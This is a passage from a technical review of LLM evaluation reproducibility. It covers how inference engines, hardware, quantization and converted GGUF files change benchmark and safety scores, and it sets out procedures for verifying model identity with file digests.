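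Engines can choose different tokens even when they compute identical scores. If two tokens tie for the highest score, PyTorch, the software on which transformers runs, picks the one with the lower token number. LMDeploy searches for the highest score in parallel, and its choice depends on which part of the search finishes first. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model lost 3.54 points on GPQA, or seven questions. Before the change, its GPQA score had been the same for all twelve seeds, so LMDeploy must have broken ties in much the same way each time on that machine, even though the choice depended on timing.

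Pape and colleagues also compared the models' internal values layer by layer. They found that small deviations accumulated from one layer to the next until a different token ranked highest. No single layer was responsible for the differences.

### How one token changes the rest of an answer

Yuan and colleagues show where two greedy runs of the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so the engine output "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it output "have".

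The two answers were identical up to that point. For the next token, one run has to continue "I know" and the other "I have", so their inputs differ even without further rounding differences. One might go on to state a formula while the other lists the quantities in the question. Nothing forces the runs back together, but they can still reach the same final answer by different routes, and a swap such as "the" for "that" may not matter.

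How often the chosen token changes depends on how close the highest token scores are. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured two quantities at millions of token positions: the margin g, which is the difference between the two highest token scores, and the shift Δ, which is how much that margin changes when the same model runs on a different GPU. The chosen token can change only if the shift is larger than the margin.

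Large margins are the norm, but about 1 percent of positions had a margin below 0.1, where the leading token is at most 10.5 percent more probable than the runner-up. In BF16, the median shift was 0.063. Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance of a flip at any one token as

p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)],

where E is the average over the observed shifts. The factor of one half is there because only a shift toward the runner-up can cause a flip. The chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is then

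1 − (1 − p)^L.

Longer answers are more likely to diverge. Suppose that every shift equals the median of 0.063 and that 0.63 percent of positions have a smaller margin, which is within the range Cooper and colleagues found. Then p is about 0.3 percent, so an answer of 300 tokens has roughly a 61 percent chance of diverging, and an answer of 3,000 tokens is almost certain to diverge. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that margins and shifts are independent. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method in which Cooper and colleagues observed any divergence, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5.

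This helps to explain why reasoning models are more sensitive. They write longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that their most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result, based on token probabilities instead of text. The team ran four models on Nvidia and Huawei GPUs and varied the other prompts processed alongside each test prompt. The probabilities fluctuated most when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and by similar amounts in all four models. If that holds more widely, a model's sensitivity depends mainly on how often its token probabilities fall in that range and how long its answers are.

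### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

Hardware and batch size, the number of prompts that the engine processes together, can also change rounding. Yuan and colleagues used vLLM with greedy decoding throughout and varied the GPU type (L40S and A100), the number of GPUs (2 and 4) and the batch size (8, 16 and 32). The next table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these twelve configurations for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, in percentage points.

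| Number format | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 |

The paper's abstract describes the 9.15 as a variation in accuracy of "up to 9%", but it is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. However, AIME 2024 is a math competition with only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of math problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point, even though 99.6 percent of the responses diverged in at least one configuration. Most of those divergences either didn't change the final answer or cancelled out in the total score.

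Yuan and colleagues compared six configurations in BF16, using random sampling at temperature 0.7, and found that averaging over more runs reduced the variation between them. The standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's average AIME score across configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per configuration to 0.4 with 64.

Cooper and colleagues made newer measurements with three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In BF16, the generated text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Even on a single GPU, up to 25 percent of the pairs of runs with different seeds differed. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, and Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences to changes in which prompts shared a batch. Pape and colleagues avoided this effect by running one prompt at a time.

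For overall scores, the choice of engine can matter much more than the choice of GPU. When Pape and colleagues repeated GSM8K on an L40 instead of an H100, no engine's score for Llama or the DeepSeek model changed by more than a point, but the DeepSeek model's scores on the L40 differed by up to 17.2 points between engines. With batches of four prompts, its scores still differed by up to 4.55 points among the four engines that supported batching, mostly because LMDeploy scored low.

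An evaluator can also mistake a change in the prompt for a hardware effect. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so if a set of runs continues past midnight, the later runs receive different tokens from the earlier ones. Cooper and colleagues found that the date change alone could make otherwise matching results appear to diverge between GPUs on up to 37.6 percent of the problems. They fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

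More precise arithmetic greatly reduces the real hardware effects. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, a modification of vLLM that stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. Fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged with LayerCast, which used 34 percent less memory than a model stored entirely in FP32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast left at most 0.51 percent of problems with different text on different GPUs. Their own method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the model's linear layers, where most of the calculation takes place. With ReproFuse, the text differed on at most 0.08 percent of problems, which was a single problem whose final answer stayed the same. Both methods make one modified engine more consistent across machines, but they wouldn't make its results match those of an engine that adds a token or applies a penalty.

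### Whether the engine changes which model wins

Pape and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under each engine. Across five engines and four benchmarks, nineteen of the twenty orderings matched the reference. This is reassuring for comparisons between models with clearly different scores, but it isn't strong evidence about models with similar scores, because most of those in the study were far apart.

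The exception was GPQA under LMDeploy, where the two models switched order. With transformers, Qwen3 4B answered 71 of the 198 questions correctly and the DeepSeek model 66. With LMDeploy, Qwen3 4B answered 70 and the DeepSeek model 71, a difference of one question. Scores near 35 percent on 198 questions have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so neither order is good evidence that one model knows more science. The tie-breaking correction restores the original order, with 69 correct answers for Qwen3 4B and 64 for the DeepSeek model.

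Another limitation of the nineteen matches is that all the models in each match ran on the same engine. Published comparisons often combine a new result with older scores from other papers, which may come from different engines. With transformers, Llama 3.1 8B beats the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 84.23 to 78.47. But if Llama's score of 74.30 on Ollama is compared with the DeepSeek score from transformers, Llama loses by about four points, or 55 questions. Rerunning either setup would not remove this reversal. Readers often can't check for this problem because papers rarely name the engine.

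The Transformers engine had the best average rank over the twenty combinations of model and benchmark, but each of four engines ranked first for at least one model. A researcher who tried several engines and reported the highest score could therefore gain a few points without improving the model. Pape and colleagues found no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately. They recommend choosing the engine before the evaluation, which would make the engine part of the approved identity.

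### A second comparison, with smaller models

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect depends on the model, the task and the generation settings. They used three small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) and six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They used a direct call to transformers as the reference and compared it with the library's ready-made pipeline, LangChain (a toolkit that adds its own prompt handling on top of that pipeline), vLLM and Ollama.

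Each combination ran in four modes: greedy decoding, random sampling with the same settings everywhere, default settings except for a fixed maximum answer length, and all default settings. The table shows how many of 33 comparisons (three models times eleven measures) differed significantly from the reference.

| Compared with a direct call to transformers | Greedy | Same sampling settings | Same length limit | All defaults |
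| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers pipeline | 0 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| LangChain | 16 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| vLLM | 10 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| Ollama | 20 | 23 | 23 | 27 |

The LangChain row shows 16 differences under greedy decoding, while the pipeline without LangChain showed none. LangChain used the same engine and identical weights, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute the differences to the way it handled the prompt.

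A statistically significant difference can still be small, because one of the benchmarks has 58,492 questions, enough to detect tiny effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, no engine changed Gemma's scores by more than 0.010 on average, while Llama's changed by an average of 0.055 with Ollama and 0.049 with LangChain. Pape and colleagues likewise found that one change lowered some models' scores by ten points but barely affected others. Checking an engine with one model therefore doesn't show that it is safe for another.

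By default, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama set no limit. Default temperatures ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. But different defaults can't explain every result in the last column. The paper lists the same defaults for the pipeline and the direct call, yet the two differed in 19 comparisons.

Masoudian and colleagues estimate that the engine accounts for roughly 39 percent of the variability that a user sees with default settings. They calculated the variance between engines of each model's score on each benchmark, then averaged these variances. The average was 0.00074 with greedy decoding and 0.00190 with default settings, and the first is 39 percent of the second. This is a share of the variation between these five setups, so it doesn't mean that the engine determines 39 percent of a score. The estimate also assumes that the effects of engine, sampling and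 defaults are additive. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may interact and describe the figure as a sequential contribution, not an exact causal one.

The case that the engine caused the differences is weaker still for Ollama, because its weights came from a separate FP16 conversion in Ollama's registry. Masoudian and colleagues argue that the conversion is part of what users accept when they choose Ollama. That is reasonable when comparing complete systems, but the 20 differences under greedy decoding then can't all be attributed to the engine.

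The vLLM results present a similar difficulty. All ten of vLLM's differences under greedy decoding came from Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute them to how vLLM does the arithmetic because, they say, the weights and precision were the same as in the reference. But the paper gives the precision as FP16 in one section and BF16 in another, so readers can't be sure the setups matched.

The repetition penalty is another possible cause. Transformers takes a penalty of 1.1 from Qwen's configuration file, whereas vLLM uses 1.0, and the penalty isn't among the settings that the paper lists as fixed for greedy decoding. Qwen is the only one of the three models whose default penalty differs between the two engines. The penalty can't explain all of the difference, because eight of Qwen's eleven measures still differed when both engines sampled with a penalty of 1.1. A greedy run with the penalty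 set to 1.0 in both engines, and with the precision recorded for each, would show how much of the difference could be due to the arithmetic.

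## Does a quantized or converted copy behave like the released weights?

The engine comparisons used models at roughly the precision of the original release, but people who run models on their own machines often use much smaller, lower-precision copies. A model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight and about 5 gigabytes at five bits.

To see what this saving does to the numbers, take four weights: 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. A four-bit integer has sixteen possible values, for example −8 to 7. The quantizer chooses a scale d that fits the largest weight into this range, here 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. It divides each weight by d and stores the nearest whole number q. The engine later restores an approximate weight:

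w ≈ d × q.

| Original weight | Stored four-bit integer | Restored from four bits | Restored from eight bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.7000 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.3307 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1213 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0386 |

The last column uses integers from −127 to 127, so the grid is much finer. If the model multiplies each weight by 1 and adds the results, the total is 0.53 with the original weights, 0.50 with the four-bit weights and 0.529 with the eight-bit weights.

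Neighboring weights form a block that shares one scale, so a single large weight makes the grid coarser for the rest. If this block also contained a weight of 2.8, the scale would be 0.4, so 0.70 would become 0.80, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would become zero. The Kaitchup's *llama.cpp GGUF quantization* gives the formula above for one group of llama.cpp formats and w = d × q + m for another, where m is the block's minimum.

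### What the labels mean

Q8_0 stores each weight as an eight-bit integer, plus a scale for every block of 32 weights. Mistral AI describes it as "very close to lossless". In Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight, K refers to a newer family of block formats, and M means a medium-sized mixture in which some sensitive tensors get more bits. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports 8.51 bits per weight for Q8_0 files and 5.00 for Q4_K_M.

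Quantization labels can be misleading for small models. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) examined quantized copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, a code-writing model. Its rows of 896 weights don't divide evenly into the 256-weight blocks that the K formats need, so the quantizer stored most of the weight matrices in four-bit formats instead. The files labeled Q2_K and Q3_K used 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

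GGUF is a file format, so converting a model to GGUF doesn't necessarily quantize it. A script first writes the developer's weights, tokenizer and configuration into a single file, usually at sixteen bits per weight. A second program can then quantize that file. The conversion also has to carry over the chat template and the tokenizer's rules.

Some quantizers also use calibration, running the model on sample text to find where rounding would do the most damage. llama.cpp saves these measurements in an importance matrix. Two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also use sample text. According to Qwen's conversion guide, AWQ adjusts the weights to make them easier to quantize. Two people who start from the same weights and choose the same label can therefore produce different files.

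### Refusals can fall while answer quality holds

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality and assume that it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on six models with one to seven billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. The 51 combinations of model and format included GGUF files from Q2_K upward, five four-bit AWQ copies and six four-bit GPTQ copies.

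The safety tests measured refusal of harmful requests, susceptibility to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar called a copy "hidden-danger" if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine copies met this definition. Mistral 7B at Q2_K narrowly missed it because its quality fell too far.

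| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
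| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B would have passed a quality check, since its BERTScore rose by more than eight points, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B would have failed the same check because they lost quality as well as safety. A developer could not correct for this problem with a general formula, because the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures was positive in some models and negative in others.

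The size of the largest losses is less certain than their existence. When a judge model labelled the responses, the largest change in refusal was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, smaller than the largest losses in the table. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9 percent of them, and none of the ten copies changed category. But keyword matching and the first judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart for Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, while the largest change the judge found for any model at Q4_K_M was 2.73 points.

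The inference engine may also have contributed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files through Ollama, the AWQ copies with AutoAWQ and the GPTQ copies with AutoGPTQ. The sixteen-bit baselines are part of the GGUF series, which suggests that they also ran in Ollama. If so, an AWQ copy differs from its baseline in software as well as weights, and part of a 60-point drop could come from a different prompt format. Running the unquantized weights in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ copies would separate these effects. The losses at Q2_K and Q3_K_S are better evidence about quantization because those files and their baselines probably ran in the same engine.

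### Small changes in English can hide larger ones elsewhere

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five quantization methods. GPTQ and AWQ stored the weights at four bits. SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8() used eight bits for both the weights and the intermediate values the model computes.

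MultiJail, one of their safety tests, consists of harmful requests in several languages. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model labelled safe.

| Model | Copy | English | Korean | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 7B | GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 7B | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
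| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

In English, the largest drop in safety score was under five points, and several scores rose slightly. Every four-bit copy scored lower in Korean and Arabic, by as much as 16.5 points. The judge labeled nonsensical or unrelated responses "invalid", so some of the lost safe responses may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice.

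A safety score can badly misrepresent a broken model. Gemma quantized with SmoothQuant produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the automatic classifiers for two other tests scored 100 percent of harmful requests as successful. Al Hakim and colleagues recognized the failure and excluded this copy from the rest of their analysis.

One safety test can also show a large change in a working copy while others show little. Quantizing Llama with GPTQ lowered its accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, from 76.5 to 34.7 percent. On two tests of whether it complies with harmful requests, its failure rate rose by only 0.6 and 1.3 points.

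The fairness results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Quantization usually reduced stereotyping on the English version of CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences. All five methods improved Qwen's StereoSet score, which combines stereotyping and language ability. On Jigsaw, which tests for bias in recognizing toxic comments, the largest drop was Gemma's, from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the original Gemma was already doing no better than chance.

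Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which choose the scale for intermediate values during the run, are more stable than static ones, which fix it in advance. However, both of their dynamic methods used eight bits, while GPTQ and AWQ used four. SmoothQuant, a static method that also uses eight bits, was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen, so the extra bits may explain most of the advantage.

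Both studies found that four-bit copies can become less safe and that the loss varies by model, but Kadadekar found much larger losses in English. The models whose refusals fell most were smaller, and the studies also used different software and prompts. Qwen2.5 7B appears in both studies. Its AWQ and GPTQ copies aren't among Kadadekar's hidden-danger cases, and their scores on Al Hakim and colleagues' English safety tests changed by at most about 2.3 points. But the GPTQ copy lost 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic, languages Kadadekar didn't test.

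### The change depends on the particular copy

To investigate why audits of quantized models contradict each other, Kaya compared three models of three to four billion parameters with their quantized copies on the same prompts. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0 percent of the time at sixteen bits and 34.8 percent at four bits. An eight-bit copy showed no significant change. The four-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

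A separate test measured whether a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun. The four-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B did this more often than the original. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test. The same quantization method therefore made one model more compliant in one test and another model less compliant in the other.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects by altering the rounding errors, which are 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04 in the four-bit example above. Kaya shuffled the errors within each block or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Six such versions changed Llama's compliance by −1.1 points on average, compared with −10.3 for the real copy. Reversing the sign of every error gave an estimated change of +3.7 points, although that result alone wasn't statistically significant.

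The specific pattern of errors therefore accounts for much of the change, though perhaps not all of it. In Llama, the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, and the three with random noise averaged +2.5. Six random versions are too few to estimate precisely the effect of a disturbance of this size by itself.

Four-bit files made from the same weights can behave differently. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kaya found no significant change in compliance after AWQ quantization and a 5.2-point decrease after GPTQ. Kadadekar found that refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 20 points with each method. The studies used different software and prompts, so both sets of results may be correct for the files tested, but neither supports a general claim about Llama 3.2 3B at four bits.

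General measures of damage don't reliably identify the affected copies. When Kaya applied only half the rounding error to Llama, the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text hardly changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal in the models' internal values stayed almost the same in every quantized copy examined, including those that refused far less.

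### Registry files that don't work

Some quantized or converted copies fail at everything. In August 2026, Patodiya ran 305 tags from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library. These were all the tags in those lines that stated their precision, had files of at most 8 gigabytes, and were for instruction-tuned models that could write code. The study also covered 22 files from popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face.

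Each copy first attempted 15 short Python problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks. These were easy problems that 23 working copies of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved. A copy counted as suspect if it solved at most two and higher-precision copies of the same model solved a median of at least eight. Suspect copies then attempted all 164 tasks, and Patodiya classed those that solved fewer than 10 percent as non-functional.

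Seven of the 305 official tags, or 2.3 percent, were non-functional. Six solved no tasks and the seventh solved six tasks. Four were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5 mini. All seven had formats between Q2_K and Q3_K_L and at most four billion parameters. Of the 48 tags with those formats and sizes, 15 percent failed.

This is a minimum count, because the method only detects a failure if a higher-precision copy works. All twelve DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B tags, including the sixteen-bit one, solved at most six of the 15 problems, so none counted as a suspect. Their files don't specify one of the tokenizer's rules, and the engine substituted a generic rule that split code indentation differently. That may not be why they failed, since 14 other tags lacked the same information and still worked. The screen seems dependable for total failures, since Patodiya ran more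 tasks on 66 of the tags that had passed and found none non-functional.

The broken models still generated text at normal speed. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote an introduction, the function's first line and a description of what it should do, but not the code itself. A safety test might record such a model as harmless because it gives no usable answers, or as dangerous if the classifier labels its output harmful, as it did with Gemma's nonsense.

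To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' weights, using the same formats and no calibration. Every tensor matched the registry's copy, although for Phi-3.5 this required an older choice of format for 32 tensors. The five files were therefore exactly what this process produces, with no sign of corruption.

Adding an importance matrix at least partly repaired most of the Qwen copies. With everything else fixed, the number of tasks solved rose from zero to 106–113 at Q2_K, 76–89 at Q3_K_M, and 80–86 at Q3_K_L. The registry's four-bit copy solved 132. The Q3_K_S copies solved at most 30, whichever calibration Patodiya tried. Surprisingly, the repaired Q2_K copies solved more tasks than the Q3_K copies, which have more bits. Patodiya hasn't identified the reason.

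The lack of calibration doesn't explain the failures by itself. The registry used the same uncalibrated recipe for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, and those copies solved at least 13 of the 15 problems. Another publisher's calibrated copies also failed. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two failed Llama copies, so the cause of their failures is unknown.

Two of the Hugging Face files, both copies of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, contained no chat template, so the engine used a generic one, and the models generated extra turns of conversation in their answers. With the correct template and the same weights, one copy's score rose from 16 to 98 of the 164 tasks, and the other's rose from 18 to 101.

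An earlier version of Patodiya's study wrongly described several of the registry's files as defective conversions because it compared them with another publisher's calibrated copies. Telling a damaged file from a recipe that doesn't work requires rebuilding the file with the same recipe.

### A matching digest and a working model

A digest check wouldn't have caught these failures, because the registry's digests matched the broken Qwen files it was serving. The five rebuilt files were also byte-for-byte unchanged when Patodiya downloaded them again in October 2026.

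Evaluators therefore need to run a file before adding it to the approved identity. Running Patodiya's 15 problems took a median of 30 seconds per copy on one consumer graphics card. The problems can reveal a total failure at writing Python, but they provide little evidence about smaller losses or other abilities.

### One model name, several evaluated objects

"Phi-3.5 mini at Q2_K" could refer to at least three different files in Patodiya's experiments. The registry's file solved none of the 164 tasks. A new file made from the same weights solved 21, because the current llama.cpp stores some tensors at higher precision under the same label. A third file, made the same way but with an importance matrix, solved 37.

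Files with different names can also be identical. The registry's Phi-3.5 file is byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names, so someone who tested all three and reported that they agreed would have tested the same file three times.

This ambiguity can lead to mistaken conclusions about quantization. SynConfRoute, an earlier study that Patodiya discusses, reported that Qwen2.5-Coder 3B scored zero on a code-completion test at Q2_K and attributed the failure to low precision. Calibrated Q2_K copies solved about two thirds of HumanEval+, so a lack of calibration could plausibly explain the zero instead, but Patodiya couldn't confirm which file the study had used.

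For a GGUF file, the weight digest, the llama.cpp version and any importance matrix would distinguish most of these cases. Some files record the matrix in their metadata, which an evaluator can read. It is much harder to learn how a copy was made when it is available only through a host.

### When a result applies to the original weights

An evaluator may report a quantized copy's result as that of the original weights only after showing that the two are equivalent on that measure. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large difference. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, run both models on the same prompts, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

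Kaya tested for equivalence using a margin of five percentage points and a 90 percent interval. When Qwen3 4B was tested on continuing a harmful reply, the judge model's labels gave an interval of −3.6 to +0.4, which is within the margin. Human labels for a sample of the same replies gave −10.8 to +0.3, which extends beyond it. Neither set of labels showed a significant change, but only the judge's labels supported equivalence.

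The number of prompts matters. Suppose the two copies get different labels on a share c of n prompts but have the same overall refusal rate. The 90 percent interval then extends on either side of the measured difference by about

1.645 × √(c / n).

If the released weights and the copy get different labels on 10 percent of prompts, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in their overall rates extends about 5.2 points either side of the measured value with 100 prompts, and 2.6 points with 400. A test with 100 prompts would therefore be too small to establish equivalence within five points, even if the measured difference were zero.

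A margin of five percentage points won't suit every claim. If the original complies with 3 percent of harmful requests, a copy that complies with almost 8 percent could still pass.

Both models should also run in the same engine with the same prompt tokens, so that the comparison doesn't include an engine effect. Kaya did this for Q4_K_M by making a sixteen-bit GGUF file from the same weights. Neither model tested showed a significant change, but the 95 percent interval for Llama ran from −0.8 to +6.0 points, so the result doesn't rule out an increase of more than five points or establish that Q4_K_M is a safe substitute.

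A copy can match the original on one measure and still differ on others. The GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 7B was close to its original on English requests but clearly worse on Arabic ones. Even an eight-bit copy with the same refusal rate can give different individual answers. In Kaya's test, where the model continues a harmful reply, at most 35 percent of the eight-bit replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts.

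A copy that scores better than the original isn't equivalent either. Al Hakim and colleagues modified AWQ to keep the 60 percent of weights most important for safety and fairness at sixteen bits. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe responses in Arabic rose from 31.9 to 89.1 percent. Reporting the higher figure as the released model's safety would be badly wrong.

If the original is too large for the evaluator to run, they can't compare the copy with it directly. They can still publish the result under a name that describes what ran, such as "Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K_M GGUF", together with the file's digest.

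## How can evaluators check identity when they run the model themselves?

Publishing a digest beside a score only helps if the digest matches the file that produced the responses. Evaluators who run a model on their own machine can check this directly, because they control the files, the engine and the server. But a single check before the run isn't enough, as the developers of a security tool called Tantular Cyber found.

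### A model file that changed during the run

Tantular Cyber is an open-source program that checks code for security flaws. Conventional scanners determine what is reported, and a small language model running in Ollama explains each finding in Indonesian. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared local models for this job on one Apple computer with 24 GB of memory. In the main comparison, each model explained the same 40 findings with three random seeds, for 120 responses per model.

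When Ollama loaded two of the models for the first time, it ran an automatic compatibility migration that rewrote their manifests to point to new weight files. Ollama used the old files for the first requests and the new files for the rest. The test harness, the program that sends the prompts and saves the results, had read the digests only once, before the run, so the original report showed the old digests for all the responses.

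One of the new files was byte-identical to the weights of the Tantular model, which served as the reference. From then on, the harness compared that model with itself under two names, so the results tracked the reference. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a finding that two different models perform equally well.

The paper doesn't name the two models, give the number of responses from each file or estimate the effect on the scores. It describes one incident with one version of Ollama, so it can't show how common such changes are. But it does show that a report with genuine, full-length digests can still be wrong.

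Ghifiardi and Rachman have since improved the harness, but they have not yet implemented most of the controls they describe. An "arm" here means all the requests to one model or setting in a comparison.

| Control | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Read the provenance again after each arm | Adopted |
| Flag any arm whose provenance changed and treat its results as exploratory | Adopted |
| Read the digest before and after each request | Planned |
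| Exclude responses with changed or missing provenance and mark the run incomplete | Planned |
| Record the code version and any uncommitted edits at the start and end, and refuse to resume after a change | Planned |
| Keep every output and a hash of every finished prompt | Planned |

The adopted controls can detect a lasting change, but they can't identify which responses came before it, so the whole arm becomes exploratory. The planned controls are part of a protocol for a new baseline that the team has not yet run, so the paper has no evidence of how well they work in practice.

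### How many responses a single check can mislabel

Suppose a harness sends 1,000 requests one after another, and the weight file changes just before request 41. The old file produces 40 responses and the new file produces 960. The harness could read the digest at different times:

| When the harness reads the digest | What the evaluator concludes |
| --- | --- |
| At the start only | All 1,000 responses came from the old file, which is wrong for 960 |
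| At the start and end | The file changed at some point, so all 1,000 responses are unknown |
| At the start and after every 100 requests | 100 responses are unknown and 900 came from the new file |
| Before and after each request | 40 responses came from the old file and 960 from the new one |

If the old file answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and the new one 60 percent, the run has 32 + 576 = 608 correct answers. An evaluator who checked the file only at the start would publish 60.8 percent under the old file's digest, about 19 points below that file's real score, and would see nothing suspicious in the record.

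### The checking procedure

An evaluator can prevent most of these errors with seven steps.

1. Write down the approved identity before the run. List the expected digest of every weight file, the tokenizer, the chat template, the engine version and the settings, and note where each expected digest came from.
2. Resolve every tag to a full digest. Save the manifest as well.
3. Recompute the SHA-256 hash of each file on disk and compare it with the approved value. The name of an Ollama blob contains the digest it should have, but only a new calculation shows that the file still has those bytes.
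4. Freeze the engine. The usual way is to run it from a container image, a packaged copy of the software and its libraries with its own digest. The graphics driver normally sits outside the image, so record that separately, along with the GPU model and the number of GPUs.
5. Load the model and ask the running server which model it has in memory. Check that the entry doesn't stand for a model on another machine. Tantular Cyber, for instance, refuses any model that Ollama marks as cloud-backed.
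6. Record the digest before and after each response. Save both readings with the response, the request settings and a hash of the finished prompt.
7. Repeat the file hashes, the engine check and the server query at the end of the run.

The expected digest has to come from the file the evaluator intends to test. If it comes from whatever file was downloaded, a wrong file will pass every later check. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Site problem for ollama pull* got the wrong file from a repository whose name ended in "V6-GGUF". The repository contained both a V5 and a V6 file in the Q8_0 format, and the tag "Q8_0" led to the V5 file without any warning.

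A commenter in the thread fetched three small manifests instead of the 36.9 GB models. The manifest for "Q8_0" matched the one for the full V5 filename, with a weight digest beginning 1ce77d0d. The full V6 filename gave a different weight digest, beginning 927d6b57, so using the full filename as the tag selected the right file. An evaluator who had approved the digest behind "Q8_0" would have recorded a match on all 1,000 responses while testing the previous version.

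Scheduled downloads are another risk, because a tag can later point to different weights. If Ollama's pull command, which updates a model, runs on a schedule during an evaluation, it can replace the approved weights. A tutorial from the hosting company centron calls scheduled pulls safe, and that may be true for someone who wants the latest version, but evaluators should turn them off until the run is over.

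*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) tests a system that retrieves old conversations so that a model can answer questions about them. The main model ran locally under the tag "qwen3.8:27b", but the paper specifies that the digest, not the tag alone, defines the experiment. It also gives a digest for the embedding model, which helps choose the passages that the main model sees. A different embedding model could change the answers even if the main model stayed the same.

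### Freezing the engine

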